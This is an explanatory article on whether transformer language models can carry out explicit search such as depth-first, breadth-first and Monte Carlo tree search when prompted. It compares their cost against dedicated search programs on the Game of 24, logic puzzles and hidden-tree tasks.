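# Explicit search by transformer language models: whether they can do it when prompted, and what it costs against dedicated search algorithms

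## Explicit search, and the difference between being unable and being inefficient

In computer science, search means solving a problem by trying possible steps, recording the attempts, and going back when a sequence of steps fails. Route planners and chess programs work this way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network. A user can ask such a model to write out its working before it answers, and that working may include alternative steps, comparisons between them and returns to earlier points. When the alternatives appear in the text, the model is carrying out explicit search. Whether transformers can do this at all is a separate question from how much computation they need for it compared with a dedicated search program,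 but people often confuse the two.

### Searching a small graph

A state is a complete description of where a problem stands, such as the position of every piece on a board. For example, a problem might have seven states, with S as the start, G as the goal, and A, B, C, D and E as the others. S leads to A or B. A leads to C or D, D leads to E, and E leads to G. B leads to G, and C leads nowhere. So there are two solutions, S–B–G with two steps and S–A–D–E–G with four.

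Expanding a state means generating every state that can directly follow it. For example, expanding A yields C and D. The frontier is the set of states that the search has found but not yet expanded. *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook (2023), describes search as a loop. Each pass removes one state from the frontier and checks whether it is the goal. If it is, the search stops. Otherwise, the search expands the state and adds its successors to the frontier. If the frontier is empty, the search reports that no solution exists. (The textbook's version stores whole paths, so that the program can return the route as well as the goal.) The loop does not specify which state to remove next, and that choice defines the search strategy.

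Depth-first search takes the newest item on the frontier and breadth-first search takes the oldest. The traces below show both on the seven-state problem, with the state to be taken next written first.

| Step | Depth-first takes | Frontier afterwards | Breadth-first takes | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A, B | S | A, B |
| 2 | A | C, D, B | A | B, C, D |
| 3 | C | D, B | B | C, D, G |
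| 4 | D | E, B | C | D, G |
| 5 | E | G, B | D | G, E |
| 6 | G, the goal | | G, the goal | |

Depth-first and breadth-first search each make five expansions. Depth-first search reaches a dead end at C, continues from D and returns the four-step route. Breadth-first search works outward level by level and returns the two-step route. G is already on its frontier after three expansions, but the loop checks whether a state is the goal only when it removes that state from the frontier, because in problems where steps have different weights, a route with a lower total weight may still turn up.

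A search method is complete if it is sure to find a solution whenever one exists. Suppose that D also led back to A, and that the program listed A ahead of E. Depth-first search with no record of where it had been would then repeat A, C, D forever, while breadth-first search would still reach G. A method is sound if it returns only valid solutions. A method that returned S–C–G would be unsound, since no move leads from S to C. An ordinary search program is almost automatically sound if the function that generates its moves is correct. A language model writes its moves as text, so it can write an illegal one.

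Best-first search adds a heuristic, an estimate of how promising each state is, and always expands the state that looks best. If the heuristic correctly puts B one step from the goal and A three steps away, the search expands only S and B before it reaches the goal. If those two estimates are swapped and the estimates for D and E are correct, the search goes through A and returns the four-step route.

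A* (pronounced "A star") adds the cost of the path so far, g, to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, h, and ranks each state by the sum, f = g + h. If h never overestimates, A* returns a lowest-cost solution. The swapped numbers break that condition because they put B three steps from a goal that is one step away. Li (2025) points out in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* that when a language model supplies part of the heuristic, the estimate may be too high, and A* is then no longer guaranteed to return a lowest-cost solution.

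Monte Carlo tree search does not need a ready-made heuristic. In each round, it moves down the tree through branches that have scored well or had few visits, adds a new state, simulates play from there to an outcome, and records that outcome for every state along the path. After many rounds, it usually picks the move with the most visits. Programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, replace the simulated play with a neural network's estimate of the outcome.

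Papers abbreviate both breadth-first search and best-first search as BFS, although only the second relies on a heuristic. The full names can mislead too. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that runs a search program around a language model, has a "breadth-first" version that is an incomplete heuristic search, because it keeps only the few states at each level that the model scores highest.

### Where a transformer can keep a search

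To produce one token, a transformer passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the positions in the text so far and transforms the result, and after the last layer the network gives a probability for every possible next token. The number of layers is the same whether the token is the word "the" or the answer to a hard maze. Search is a chain of dependent steps, because a program can't expand D until it has found D by expanding A. With a fixed number of layers, a single pass can carry out only a limited number of these steps.

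A model can get around the limit by writing out its intermediate steps. Each new token joins the input to the next pass, so a model that has written "frontier: C, D, B" can read the list back when it produces its next words, and the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text. A program can remove C from its list in one operation, but a model can only add text, so it must either write the list again or work out from the whole record what is still open. The record must also fit within the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in.

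Experiments have tested search in four settings, and a result from one may not hold in another. A model that must answer at once, with no written working, has to do any searching inside a single pass. For in-context search on request, researchers instruct an ordinary model to write out a search, perhaps after showing it a worked example of depth-first search. Researchers can also train a model for in-context search, either on transcripts of search algorithms or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching right answers. Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, are mostly trained by reinforcement learning.

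The remaining arrangement is external search, in which an ordinary program runs the search and calls the model to propose or judge steps. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes a search agent that holds the frontier, selects what to expand and tracks progress, while the model keeps no state between calls. A good score in this setting is therefore weak evidence that the model could have kept the frontier on its own. Sharon also describes chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model for intermediate steps, as linear and non-backtracking, because the model commits to each step once it has written it. This description fits the prompting methods of 2022 better than it fits reasoning models, which can write that a line has failed and return to an earlier one.

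### The question as two commenters left it in 2024

In June 2024 eggsyntax, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, asked in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* whether language models can reason carefully in situations new to them. Forecasts of human-level AI within a few years seemed to depend on the answer. Models of the time did badly at rearranging colored blocks according to rules, and worse when the experimenters disguised the wording.

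In the comments, one reader argued that language models are inherently bad at search in a new domain and that making them larger would not help. eggsyntax replied by citing a paper on look-ahead in Leela, a transformer that plays chess. Another commenter, ChosunOne, objected that the paper examined look-ahead along a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. In actual games, a Monte Carlo tree search program wrapped around the network makes that comparison. ChosunOne would have expected a chess program that didn't need tree search if transformers were any good at search.

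eggsyntax at first doubted that the distinction was a principled one. Search is only look-ahead on several lines, compared, and why would a network learn to look ahead at all if not in order to search? ChosunOne answered that the network might simply recognize familiar lines in the position in front of it. At that point eggsyntax withdrew the paper as evidence of search, without conceding that language models are inherently bad at it. ChosunOne, for their part, did not defend the strong claim either. A transformer was not completely incapable of search, they wrote, but was "probably pretty inefficient at doing it when prompted to."

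That is a much better question than the one the thread began with, though ChosunOne put no figure on the inefficiency. A different LessWrong post, *LLMs and computation complexity*, shows how easily inefficiency gets treated as inability. It calls executing an algorithm one token at a time hopelessly inefficient, then predicts that a language model has no chance against Stockfish, the leading chess program, because the model lacks the ability to search the game tree deeply enough. With a clock running, a player that needs a thousand times the computation for each position cannot look as far ahead. Enough inefficiency therefore amounts to inability under a fixed computing budget, but a claim that relies on this should state the budget.

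eggsyntax's own view moved quickly. Four months after the post, o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, was doing far better on the block problems, disguised ones included. Looking back after eighteen months, eggsyntax judged that essentially all the skeptical evidence they had found most compelling had failed to hold for frontier models within those four months. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an overview of the series that the post began, they report seeing no fundamental architectural limitation. None of this settles ChosunOne's point, which was about price.

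### Four claims that sound alike

"Transformers can't search" may mean that the architecture cannot represent a search with any setting of its weights. Only a proof, or failure across every size and kind of training, could support that claim. For in-context search, theory suggests the opposite. eggsyntax cites *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* for the result that transformers are capable of general reasoning if they can write out intermediate steps, and adds that this leaves open whether training on next-token prediction ever produces that ability. The fixed number of layers does constrain search within a single pass, so the claim has to be considered separately for that case.

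It may instead mean that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. Researchers can test this by keeping the architecture and changing the data. Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on practically unlimited computer-generated graph problems. They found that the models do learn to search when the training distribution is right, although the models still had trouble with larger graphs. At least some earlier failures may therefore have had more to do with the data than with the architecture.

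A model may also be able to search but not do so when asked, instead following the first plausible line or guessing and then writing a justification. If a clearer prompt, a worked example or a little extra training brings a sudden improvement, the model probably had the ability already. *What's the Plan?* (2024) concluded from detailed experiments that language models "lack essential search and world modeling capabilities". Such experiments can show that particular models did not search under particular prompts, but further work is needed to tell which of the reasons given so far is the right one.

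The last claim, ChosunOne's, is that the model does search, but very inefficiently. If so, its success rate should rise with more tokens, model calls or repeated attempts, whereas the success rate of a model that cannot search should level off however many it uses.

In practice the curve is harder to interpret than that, because a model can be capable of a task and still fail it often. eggsyntax passes on an argument from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken: a system that fails at 5% of its steps will usually fail a task that needs fifteen correct steps in a row. Its chance of success is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. With five independent attempts and a dependable way of checking answers, the chance of at least one success passes 95%, so the weakness here is inefficiency. At 150 steps, the chance of success on one attempt drops below one in two thousand. Repetition alone would then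 take thousands of attempts on average, so what matters is whether the model can search, meaning catch an error halfway and go back.

Blind guessing also succeeds more often with more attempts, so a rising curve is evidence of search only if it rises faster than random sampling would on the same budget, or if the model's written working shows a search. A reader can at least check the working against the problem line by line, to see whether each move is legal, whether an abandoned branch was really a dead end, and whether the model resumed from a state it had actually reached.

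### What to count

A claim about efficiency needs a unit. Papers use states visited, expansions, tokens, arithmetic operations, seconds or money, and which of two methods is more efficient can depend on the unit.

*Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case, using the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined in six ways, counting both orders of subtraction and division, so there are 36 possible first moves. Each first move leaves three numbers and 18 possible second moves, and each second move leaves two numbers and 6 possible final moves. The complete space therefore has at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states.

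Tree of Thoughts explores very little of this. In the configuration that Katz and colleagues analyze, it expands 15 states and generates 45. Each expansion takes one model call, and so does evaluating each new state, for a total of 60 calls. Katz and colleagues instead had a language model write two short functions, one to generate moves and one to recognize a solution, which took about two exchanges and a little help from the user. They put the functions into a plain breadth-first search and ran it on 1,362 puzzles, which took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds in total, depending on the version of the code. They put a single call to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 7 seconds.

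| Per puzzle | Tree of Thoughts | Breadth-first code |
|---|---|---|
| States generated | 45 | up to 4,573 |
| Model calls | 60 | none, once the code exists |
| Time | about 420 seconds, one call after another | 0.003 to 0.005 seconds |
| Puzzles solved | 75% of 100 medium-difficulty puzzles | all 1,361 that have a solution |

The language model visits about a hundredth as many states as brute force but takes something like a hundred thousand times as long. The time for Tree of Thoughts was calculated by multiplication, not measured, and running calls in parallel would shorten it, but brute force would still be much faster. The puzzle also favors brute force because its search space is so small. Li makes a similar point about the Game of 24, that listing every move may take less computation than asking a model for good ones. In a space too large to enumerate, visiting a hundredth as many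 states could make up for much of the extra time spent on each one.

Katz and colleagues compare methods by the number of model calls, which counts a chain-of-thought answer as one call whatever its length. A reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens of in-context search therefore uses one-sixtieth as many calls as Tree of Thoughts, though it may generate more tokens. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its own next steps as a heuristic, and proves a bound on the number of states the search expands and therefore on the number of steps the model generates. A bound on tokens would also require a limit on the length of each step.

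*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), recommends that papers report elapsed time and give separate figures for the computation spent on proposing steps, evaluating them and verifying answers. It estimates the model's share of the computation at roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Counting operations has the advantage that the result does not depend on the hardware, unlike elapsed time. Costs in dollars depend on both the hardware and the provider's prices, so they need a date.

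Even counting states requires care, because "state" has a second meaning in this literature. For Sharon, a state in Tree of Thoughts is the whole sequence of steps the model has written so far, and two different sequences may lead to the same position. A classical program that recognizes repeated positions would count one state where the tree has two.

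## Puzzles with a search method in the prompt

### One puzzle as a tree

In the Game of 24, a player given 4, 9, 10 and 13 might subtract 9 from 13, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then subtract 4 from 10, which leaves 4 and 6, and then multiply 4 by 6 to get 24. Each state is the list of remaining numbers. There are 36 choices for the first move, 18 for the second and 6 for the third, which makes 3,888 complete sequences of moves.

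Nine of those lines reach 24. They all come from two solutions, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and 4 × (9 + 10 − 13), worked in different orders or with signs reversed. Seven of the 36 first moves keep a solution within reach:

| First move | Numbers left | One way to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6, then 6 × 4 |
| 9 − 13 = −4 | −4, 4, 10 | 10 + (−4) = 6, then 6 × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4, then 6 × 4 |
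| 4 − 10 = −6 | −6, 9, 13 | 9 − 13 = −4, then (−6) × (−4) |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 × 4 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | 9 − 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 |
| 10 − 13 = −3 | −3, 4, 9 | 9 + (−3) = 6, then 6 × 4 |

The other 29 first moves are dead ends, but this isn't obvious from the numbers they leave. After 4 + 9 = 13, for example, a program has to generate 18 + 108 = 126 more states to be sure that 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24. Depth-first search does this for every wrong first move it takes, a weakness that *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* calls the initial-commitment problem. A good heuristic therefore saves the most work at the first move.

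The same space can be counted in other ways. A program that treats 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 as different moves has 48, 24 and 8 choices at its three steps, or 9,216 lines. Counting whole formulas gives 7,680, from 24 orders of the numbers, 64 combinations of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of nearly 13,000 expressions without showing the calculation.

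### Describing a search to the model

In *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (February 2025), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model solves more of these puzzles when prompted to search. They used 100 puzzles from the harder part of a public collection. Their "high-level" prompt gives the rules and tells the model to use "the idea of search" in its intermediate steps, but does not name a search method.

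The "low-level" prompt tells the model to first judge whether the current numbers could make 24, and to drop them if they could not. Otherwise, the model should try to solve the puzzle directly and check its answer. If that fails, it should combine pairs of numbers to get smaller puzzles, score each one (1.0 for sure, 0.5 for likely, 0.1 for impossible) and work on the highest-scoring first. When a smaller puzzle fails, it should go back to another. The prompt also forbids the model to write code, since a short program would solve every puzzle.

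| Model | Plain prompt | High-level prompt | Low-level prompt | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 24% | 31% | 100 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | not separate | 62% | 70% | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not separate | 85% | 95% | 20 |

GPT-4o is a non-reasoning OpenAI model from 2024. The other two are early reasoning models from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek. Lin and colleagues used the reasoning models' plain-prompt results as the high-level results, on the grounds that these models search without being told to. For these two models, the table therefore shows only what the detailed procedure added.

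Most of these gains are small relative to the number of puzzles and could be due to chance, because the models' output is partly random. DeepSeek-R1 went from 17 solved puzzles to 19, QwQ solved eight more, and GPT-4o solved seven more with the low-level prompt than with the high-level one. GPT-4o's rise from 13% to 31% is too large to attribute to chance. Still, the prompt mattered less than the model. QwQ with no method in the prompt solved twice as many puzzles as GPT-4o with the full procedure.

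### The same puzzles with a program in charge

Plain depth-first search and breadth-first search both solved all 100 puzzles, in an average of 1,623 and 3,429 steps respectively. When the programs skipped states they had already visited, the averages fell to 1,385 for depth-first search and 1,306 for breadth-first search.

For an ordinary program, Lin and colleagues count search steps by adding up expansions, states visited and checks of final answers, which helps to explain why their exhaustive search takes 12,928 steps in a game with 3,888 lines. For a method that uses a language model, they count each model call as one step, the same as one state visited by a program. They don't count tokens, so the number of steps doesn't measure how much work GPT-4o did when it searched in its own text.

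Lin and colleagues compared these programs with external search. The best-known design is in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). For each state, a program prompts GPT-4 to propose next moves. It then prompts GPT-4 three times to rate each resulting state as sure, likely or impossible to reach 24, and keeps the five states with the best ratings. It has an answer after three rounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a controlling program a harness.

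With this program around it, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 puzzles, compared with 4% using chain-of-thought prompting. When the program kept only one state at each level, GPT-4 solved 45%. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first move, which Yao and colleagues note is the first three words, such as "4 + 9".

The Game of 24 version never returns to a state it has dropped. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first version that backtracks. It filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 20% without backtracking. Some failures came from GPT-4's mistaken judgments about words. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete word in one of the grids, for a misspelling of "agenda". When GPT-4 wrongly calls a word impossible, the program abandons a branch that may contain the solution.

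Sel and colleagues report that this method takes an average of 109 calls per puzzle in the Game of 24. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the figure at about 280, based on about 70 states at four calls each, because it counts all three ratings of every state separately.

Lin and colleagues built their own version of this beam search (a search that keeps a fixed number of states at each level) and compared it with a new method, SEAL (Search via Learning). SEAL's program runs the procedure from the low-level prompt. It prompts the model to judge, solve and rank states, explores the most promising state in depth first, and tests proposed answers with an exact checker.

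| Method | Puzzles solved | Steps per puzzle | Of these, model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100% | 1,623 | 0 |
| Beam search, GPT-4o | 81% | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Beam search, GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 77 | 77 |
| Beam search, Qwen2.5-72B | 35% | 124 | 124 |
| SEAL, GPT-4o | 100% | 66.8 | 55.9 |
| SEAL, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 40.5 | 33.4 |
| SEAL, Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 84.9 | 68.5 |

(A second table in the paper gives SEAL with GPT-4o as 99% and 65.6 steps.)

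SEAL takes between one-fortieth and one-twentieth as many steps as depth-first search, but most of its steps are model calls. It visits fewer states, each of which takes very little compute on this puzzle.

Comparing GPT-4o with itself is more informative. When it followed SEAL's procedure in its own text, it solved 31% of the puzzles. When a program ran the same procedure and called GPT-4o for the judgments, it solved nearly all of them, so GPT-4o was good enough at proposing and judging moves. The program also kept the record of open states, tested answers exactly, and continued for some 56 calls, where the model alone might have stopped. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three contributions. The answer checker was probably not the main one, because GPT-4o-mini still solved 90% when Lin and colleagues removed both the checker and the attempts at direct solution.

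### Showing a worked search

Some researchers have tried to return control of the search to the model. Wei and colleagues list Autonomous Tree-Search (2023), a fixed prompt with instructions to search roughly breadth-first, and LLM-First Search (2025), in which the model decides whether to widen the search or go deeper. Other researchers put a complete worked search in the prompt for the model to imitate.

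The first attempt, reported in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), failed. Saparov and He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a predecessor of ChatGPT, logic problems about invented creatures. Each problem had premises such as "every vumpus is a numpus" and "Alex is a zumpus", and a statement to prove or disprove. In one set of five-step problems, 93% of the model's steps were valid deductions. But when more than one valid deduction was available, the model often made one that led away from the goal, and the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

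Saparov and He then replaced the worked examples with ones that followed a depth-first search, including wrong turns and recoveries. On 100 difficult problems, the model gave a correct proof 55% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the original examples. This experiment gave no evidence that the model had learned to backtrack from the new examples.

The following year, by contrast, Sel and colleagues got GPT-4 to solve 71% of the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles that Yao and colleagues had used. Their prompt contained five worked searches, and GPT-4 imitated them in a single response to each puzzle. Each worked search gives a first move, such as 11 + 1, and the numbers it leaves (12, 10, 5). Below that, it lists possible second moves and the results they could lead to, until one line reaches 24 or the search moves on to another first move.

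| Method with GPT-4 | Solved | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4% | 1 | 421 | 46 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 69% | 109 | 13,900 | 5,500 |
| Algorithm of Thoughts | 71% | 1 | 5,450 | 998 |

Tree of Thoughts used more than a hundred times as many calls as the new prompt and generated between five and six times as many tokens. The token ratio is closer to the real reduction in computation, although the time spent waiting for a hundred separate replies also matters for some purposes.

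Some failures were clerical. In 3% of the puzzles, GPT-4 found a solution but failed to identify it and kept searching. In another 4%, it found a solution but wrote the final formula incorrectly. If both groups count as successes, the score is 78%. In a further 9%, it reached the length limit before finding a solution.

Sel and colleagues also make the bolder claim that a model shown an algorithm can outperform it, because GPT-4 visited fewer states than depth-first search did. But GPT-4 missed 29% of the solvable puzzles, all of which depth-first search solves. The examples in the prompt came from searches that the researchers wrote down while solving puzzles themselves, so the choice of first moves reflected human hunches. GPT-4 was therefore imitating a guided search, which one would expect to visit fewer states than an unguided one. On crosswords, Sel and colleagues report 52% of words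 correct against 46.5% for Tree of Thoughts. They say they took the 46.5% from the original Tree of Thoughts paper, but Yao and colleagues report 60% there.

Worked searches may have helped GPT-4 and not text-davinci-002 because GPT-4 is the stronger model, although the tasks also differed. GPT-3.5, which lies between them in strength, solved 3% of the Game of 24 puzzles whether its prompt contained chain-of-thought examples or worked searches. When Sel and colleagues trained it further, 900 chains of thought raised its score to 12%, and 900 searches raised it to 63%. This training did not change the architecture, so the architecture was not what had kept GPT-3.5 at 3%. Among stronger models, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved 6% with plain examples in the prompt, and worked searches raised their scores to 68% and 55%.

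A model may imitate the look of an algorithm without executing it accurately. In *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?*, Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues (2024) asked models to carry out breadth-first search, depth-first search and three other procedures on small graphs, and scored every step. GPT-4o did much better when the prompts led it through the steps than when they asked only for the result. Common errors were leaving out nodes that belonged in the answer and adding ones that didn't. The test supplied the correct earlier steps each time, so a mistake could not carry over into the next step, as it would in a search that a model writes alone.

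### Harder problems and longer working

Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Unsolvable* that many reported failures of language models reflect weak prompting rather than inability. Earlier studies had mostly given models a few problems with their answers, or a hint to think step by step, and had found success rates near zero on the hardest instances. Xia and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if the prompt demonstrated a search and the model had room to write out a long search of its own.

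The experiments used four kinds of problem at the highest difficulty level of existing benchmarks, with 100 instances of each. Two were abstract, including Vertex Cover, where the task is to choose a limited number of points in a network so that every connection touches at least one of them. The other two were planning a trip and planning a series of meetings. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, chosen because a user can switch their long "thinking" on or off. Each model received three kinds of example: answers alone, worked solutions that go straight to the answer, and worked depth-first searches with backtracking. The percentages below are for two of the tasks, with thinking switched on.

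| Task and model | Answers alone | Straight solutions | Depth-first searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Vertex Cover, Qwen3 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Trip planning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 26% | 40% |
| Trip planning, Qwen3 | 0% | 24% | 30% |

With thinking off, neither model scored above 3% on these two tasks with any prompt. Taking the best of three attempts, or asking the model to revise its answer, raised scores to at most 9%. Using only examples or only long working helped little.

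Xia and colleagues are right that a score of 4% was poor evidence of inability, because the same model reached 40% when only the examples in its prompt changed. Their headline thirtyfold improvement is less impressive than it sounds, since it starts from about 1%. Search also contributed less than the title of the experiment suggests. Solutions with no backtracking account for 22 of Claude's 36 extra points and 24 of Qwen3's 30 on trip planning, and for 19 of Claude's 29 on Vertex Cover. Much of the benefit apparently came from showing the models how to set out a solution to that kind of problem.

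Backtracking in the examples added another 6 to 14 points in those three cases. Only the largest difference is clearly more than chance on its own, but all three are in the same direction, and I would not expect chance to produce them together very often.

The paper also includes a theorem that a transformer prompted in this way can solve every problem in the class NP with a written search of moderate length. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. The theorem limits only the number of tokens along the one path that succeeds. A real model can't identify that path in advance and has to write out failed paths too, so the theorem doesn't limit the total number of tokens the search needs.

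The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before. Current models are much stronger, so the scores are no guide to what a model can solve today. Comparisons between prompts on the same model are more likely to still hold.

### Searching, or guessing and checking

A search prompt can improve a model's results even if the model doesn't search. The model may search by keeping partial results, comparing them, and returning to one when another fails. Or it may write complete guesses one at a time, check each, and stop at the first that works. Longer answers help in both cases.

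Lin and colleagues print two samples of QwQ's working that show the difference. Given 4, 5, 6 and 10 with a plain prompt, the model went through fourteen numbered options until it reached (10 − 4) × 5 − 6. Most of the options printed are complete formulas followed by a remark that the result is not 24. Each guess started again from the original four numbers. Lin and colleagues observe that the reasoning models generally worked this way, which they consider inefficient.

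With the low-level prompt and the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 12, QwQ first made about a dozen direct guesses. It then combined 3 and 3 to get 6, tried five ways of finishing from 6, 7 and 12, and gave up. It went back and combined 3 and 7, but gave up after four more attempts. Then it combined 3 and 12 and found (3 + 12 − 7) × 3. This is explicit search, since the model wrote down alternative states and twice returned to an earlier point. The search was loose, though, because the model tried only a few of the 108 ways to continue from each state it abandoned, even though both were in fact dead ends. It also considered only addition as a first move, and it found the answer before the stage where it should have ranked the states. One sample can't show that this way of working is typical or shorter.

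Repeated sampling without a search prompt is a better comparison. GPT-4o solved 24% of the puzzles with the high-level prompt. With no search prompt, it solved 23% when Lin and colleagues took a majority vote over ten answers, and 24% when it chose the best of several answers itself. The high-level prompt therefore worked about as well as asking GPT-4o several times. The low-level prompt did slightly better, but the difference may be due to chance.

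The worked searches of Sel and colleagues pass this test easily. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 chain-of-thought attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, which amounts to having a perfect checker. GPT-4 solved 49% this way, using about 4,600 tokens per puzzle. A single worked search of about 1,000 tokens, with no checker, solved 71%. If each chain-of-thought attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 100 attempts would have solved 98% of the puzzles, so GPT-4 was evidently repeating the same mistakes on the puzzles it missed. A written search can avoid this because the failed first moves are in the text and the model can try a different one.

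The Game of 24 is an easy test for a model that guesses whole solutions, because it has only three moves and a complete formula takes hardly more text than a partial result. Even in games with longer lines of play, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models that considered more first moves won more often, while looking further ahead made no detectable difference. But guessing whole solutions gets worse very quickly as problems get longer. With six choices at each of fifteen moves, there are about 470 billion complete sequences, and a model that starts again from the beginning after every failure is unlikely to find a rare solution among them.

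## Choosing the next branch in a hidden tree

A model searching in the Game of 24 has to generate moves, evaluate the results and choose which state to try next, so a failure could come from any of the three. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) isolated the last step. An ordinary program supplies and scores the branches, and the model only chooses which state on the frontier to visit next.

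### The task

The program builds a tree and hides it from the model. A few of the leaves, the states with nothing below them, carry a reward between 0 and 1. The search starts at the root, s₀. When the model visits a state s, the program lists its children, N(s), and gives a noisy estimate of its value, V(s). This value is the average reward from walking down from s to a leaf, choosing every branch at random. The program can estimate it from a few such walks. At a leaf, the estimate is exact.

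After t steps, the frontier is every listed state that the model has not visited:

F(t) = (N(s₀) ∪ N(s₁) ∪ … ∪ N(s_t)) \ {s₀, s₁, …, s_t}

The model may pick any state in F(t), including one it passed over many steps earlier. It has T steps, far too few to cover the tree. The main measure is the hit rate, the share of runs that reach the leaf with the highest reward.

Kim and colleagues call this "bandit feedback", after the problem of a gambler who plays a row of slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems without a tree.

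### Three strategies on a small tree

Uniform leaf sampling picks a frontier state at random. Greedy leaf sampling finds the visited state with the highest reading and picks one of its children, because the children don't have readings yet.

The third strategy is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. It starts each step at the root and moves down. If the current state has unvisited children, it visits one of them. Otherwise, it moves to the child with the highest value of

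average + 0.1 × √(ln(2n) / m)

where the average covers all readings taken at that child or below it, m is the number of those readings, and n is the number for the parent. The second term favors branches that the search has neglected. The variant also skips any branch it has fully explored, which standard Monte Carlo tree search does not do.

Suppose the root leads to A and B, A leads to C and D, and B leads to E and F. Each of C, D, E and F has two leaves, with rewards of 0.4 and 0.2 under C, 0.3 and 0.1 under D, 0 and 0 under E, and 1.0 and 0.6 under F. The root's true value is 0.325, but its reading is 0.15. The other readings are accurate, and both strategies happen to start with A.

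| Step | Greedy visits | Reason | Tree search visits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, reads 0.25 | tie with B | A, reads 0.25 | tie with B |
| 2 | C, reads 0.30 | A's 0.25 beats the root's 0.15 | B, reads 0.40 | the root's unvisited child |
| 3 | first leaf of C, 0.40 | C's 0.30 is the highest | F, reads 0.80 | B's 0.40 beats A's 0.25 |
| 4 | second leaf of C, 0.20 | C's 0.30 is the highest | E, reads 0 | B now averages 0.60, and E is unvisited |

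Tree search then returns to F and finds the best leaf on step 5 or 6. Greedy sampling goes on to D and both of its leaves, and doesn't visit B until step 8, because one unlucky reading at the root put B behind everything under A. Tree search recovers from bad readings more easily because it averages them, but it is not always faster. Greedy sampling could have found the best leaf on step 3 if it had started with B.

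### How the language models did

Kim and colleagues tested language models on 200 binary trees of depth 6. Each tree had 126 states below the root, including 64 leaves. Eight randomly chosen leaves carried rewards, seven of them ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 and the eighth worth 1.0. The budget was 50 steps.

The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. Gemini and Qwen ran both with and without their thinking modes. Kim and colleagues plot the hit rates as bars without printing percentages, but they report that the language models fell short of the stronger reference strategies. Qwen3-8B did about as well as uniform leaf sampling, and Qwen3-8B with thinking did worse.

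Qwen3-8B seems to have done worse than it would have by ignoring the feedback and working through the tree in order. A depth-first search of that kind would reach 24 of the 64 leaves in 50 steps, for a hit rate of 37.5%. Uniform sampling spends many of its 50 steps on shallow states and reaches only about 15 leaves, so it should find the best one about a quarter of the time.

In this task, Qwen3-8B didn't even visit fewer states than dedicated search algorithms, although language models did in the Game of 24. This is probably because the numbers here are only labels for the states, so the model can't use what it has learned about arithmetic, words or the world to pick a promising branch.

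The prompt may also have contributed. It explains the readings and the goal, but names no strategy and allows no reply except the number of the chosen state. Without thinking, a model has to work out the frontier from the conversation so far and compare its members in the few forward passes that produce that number. That limit can't explain why Qwen3-8B did worse with thinking switched on. The test also had no condition in which the prompt gave a rule such as "choose a child of the state with the highest score", so it measured only which strategy the models adopted on their own. A model that chooses badly without a rule might still follow a good one when given it.

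### Building the strategies into a transformer

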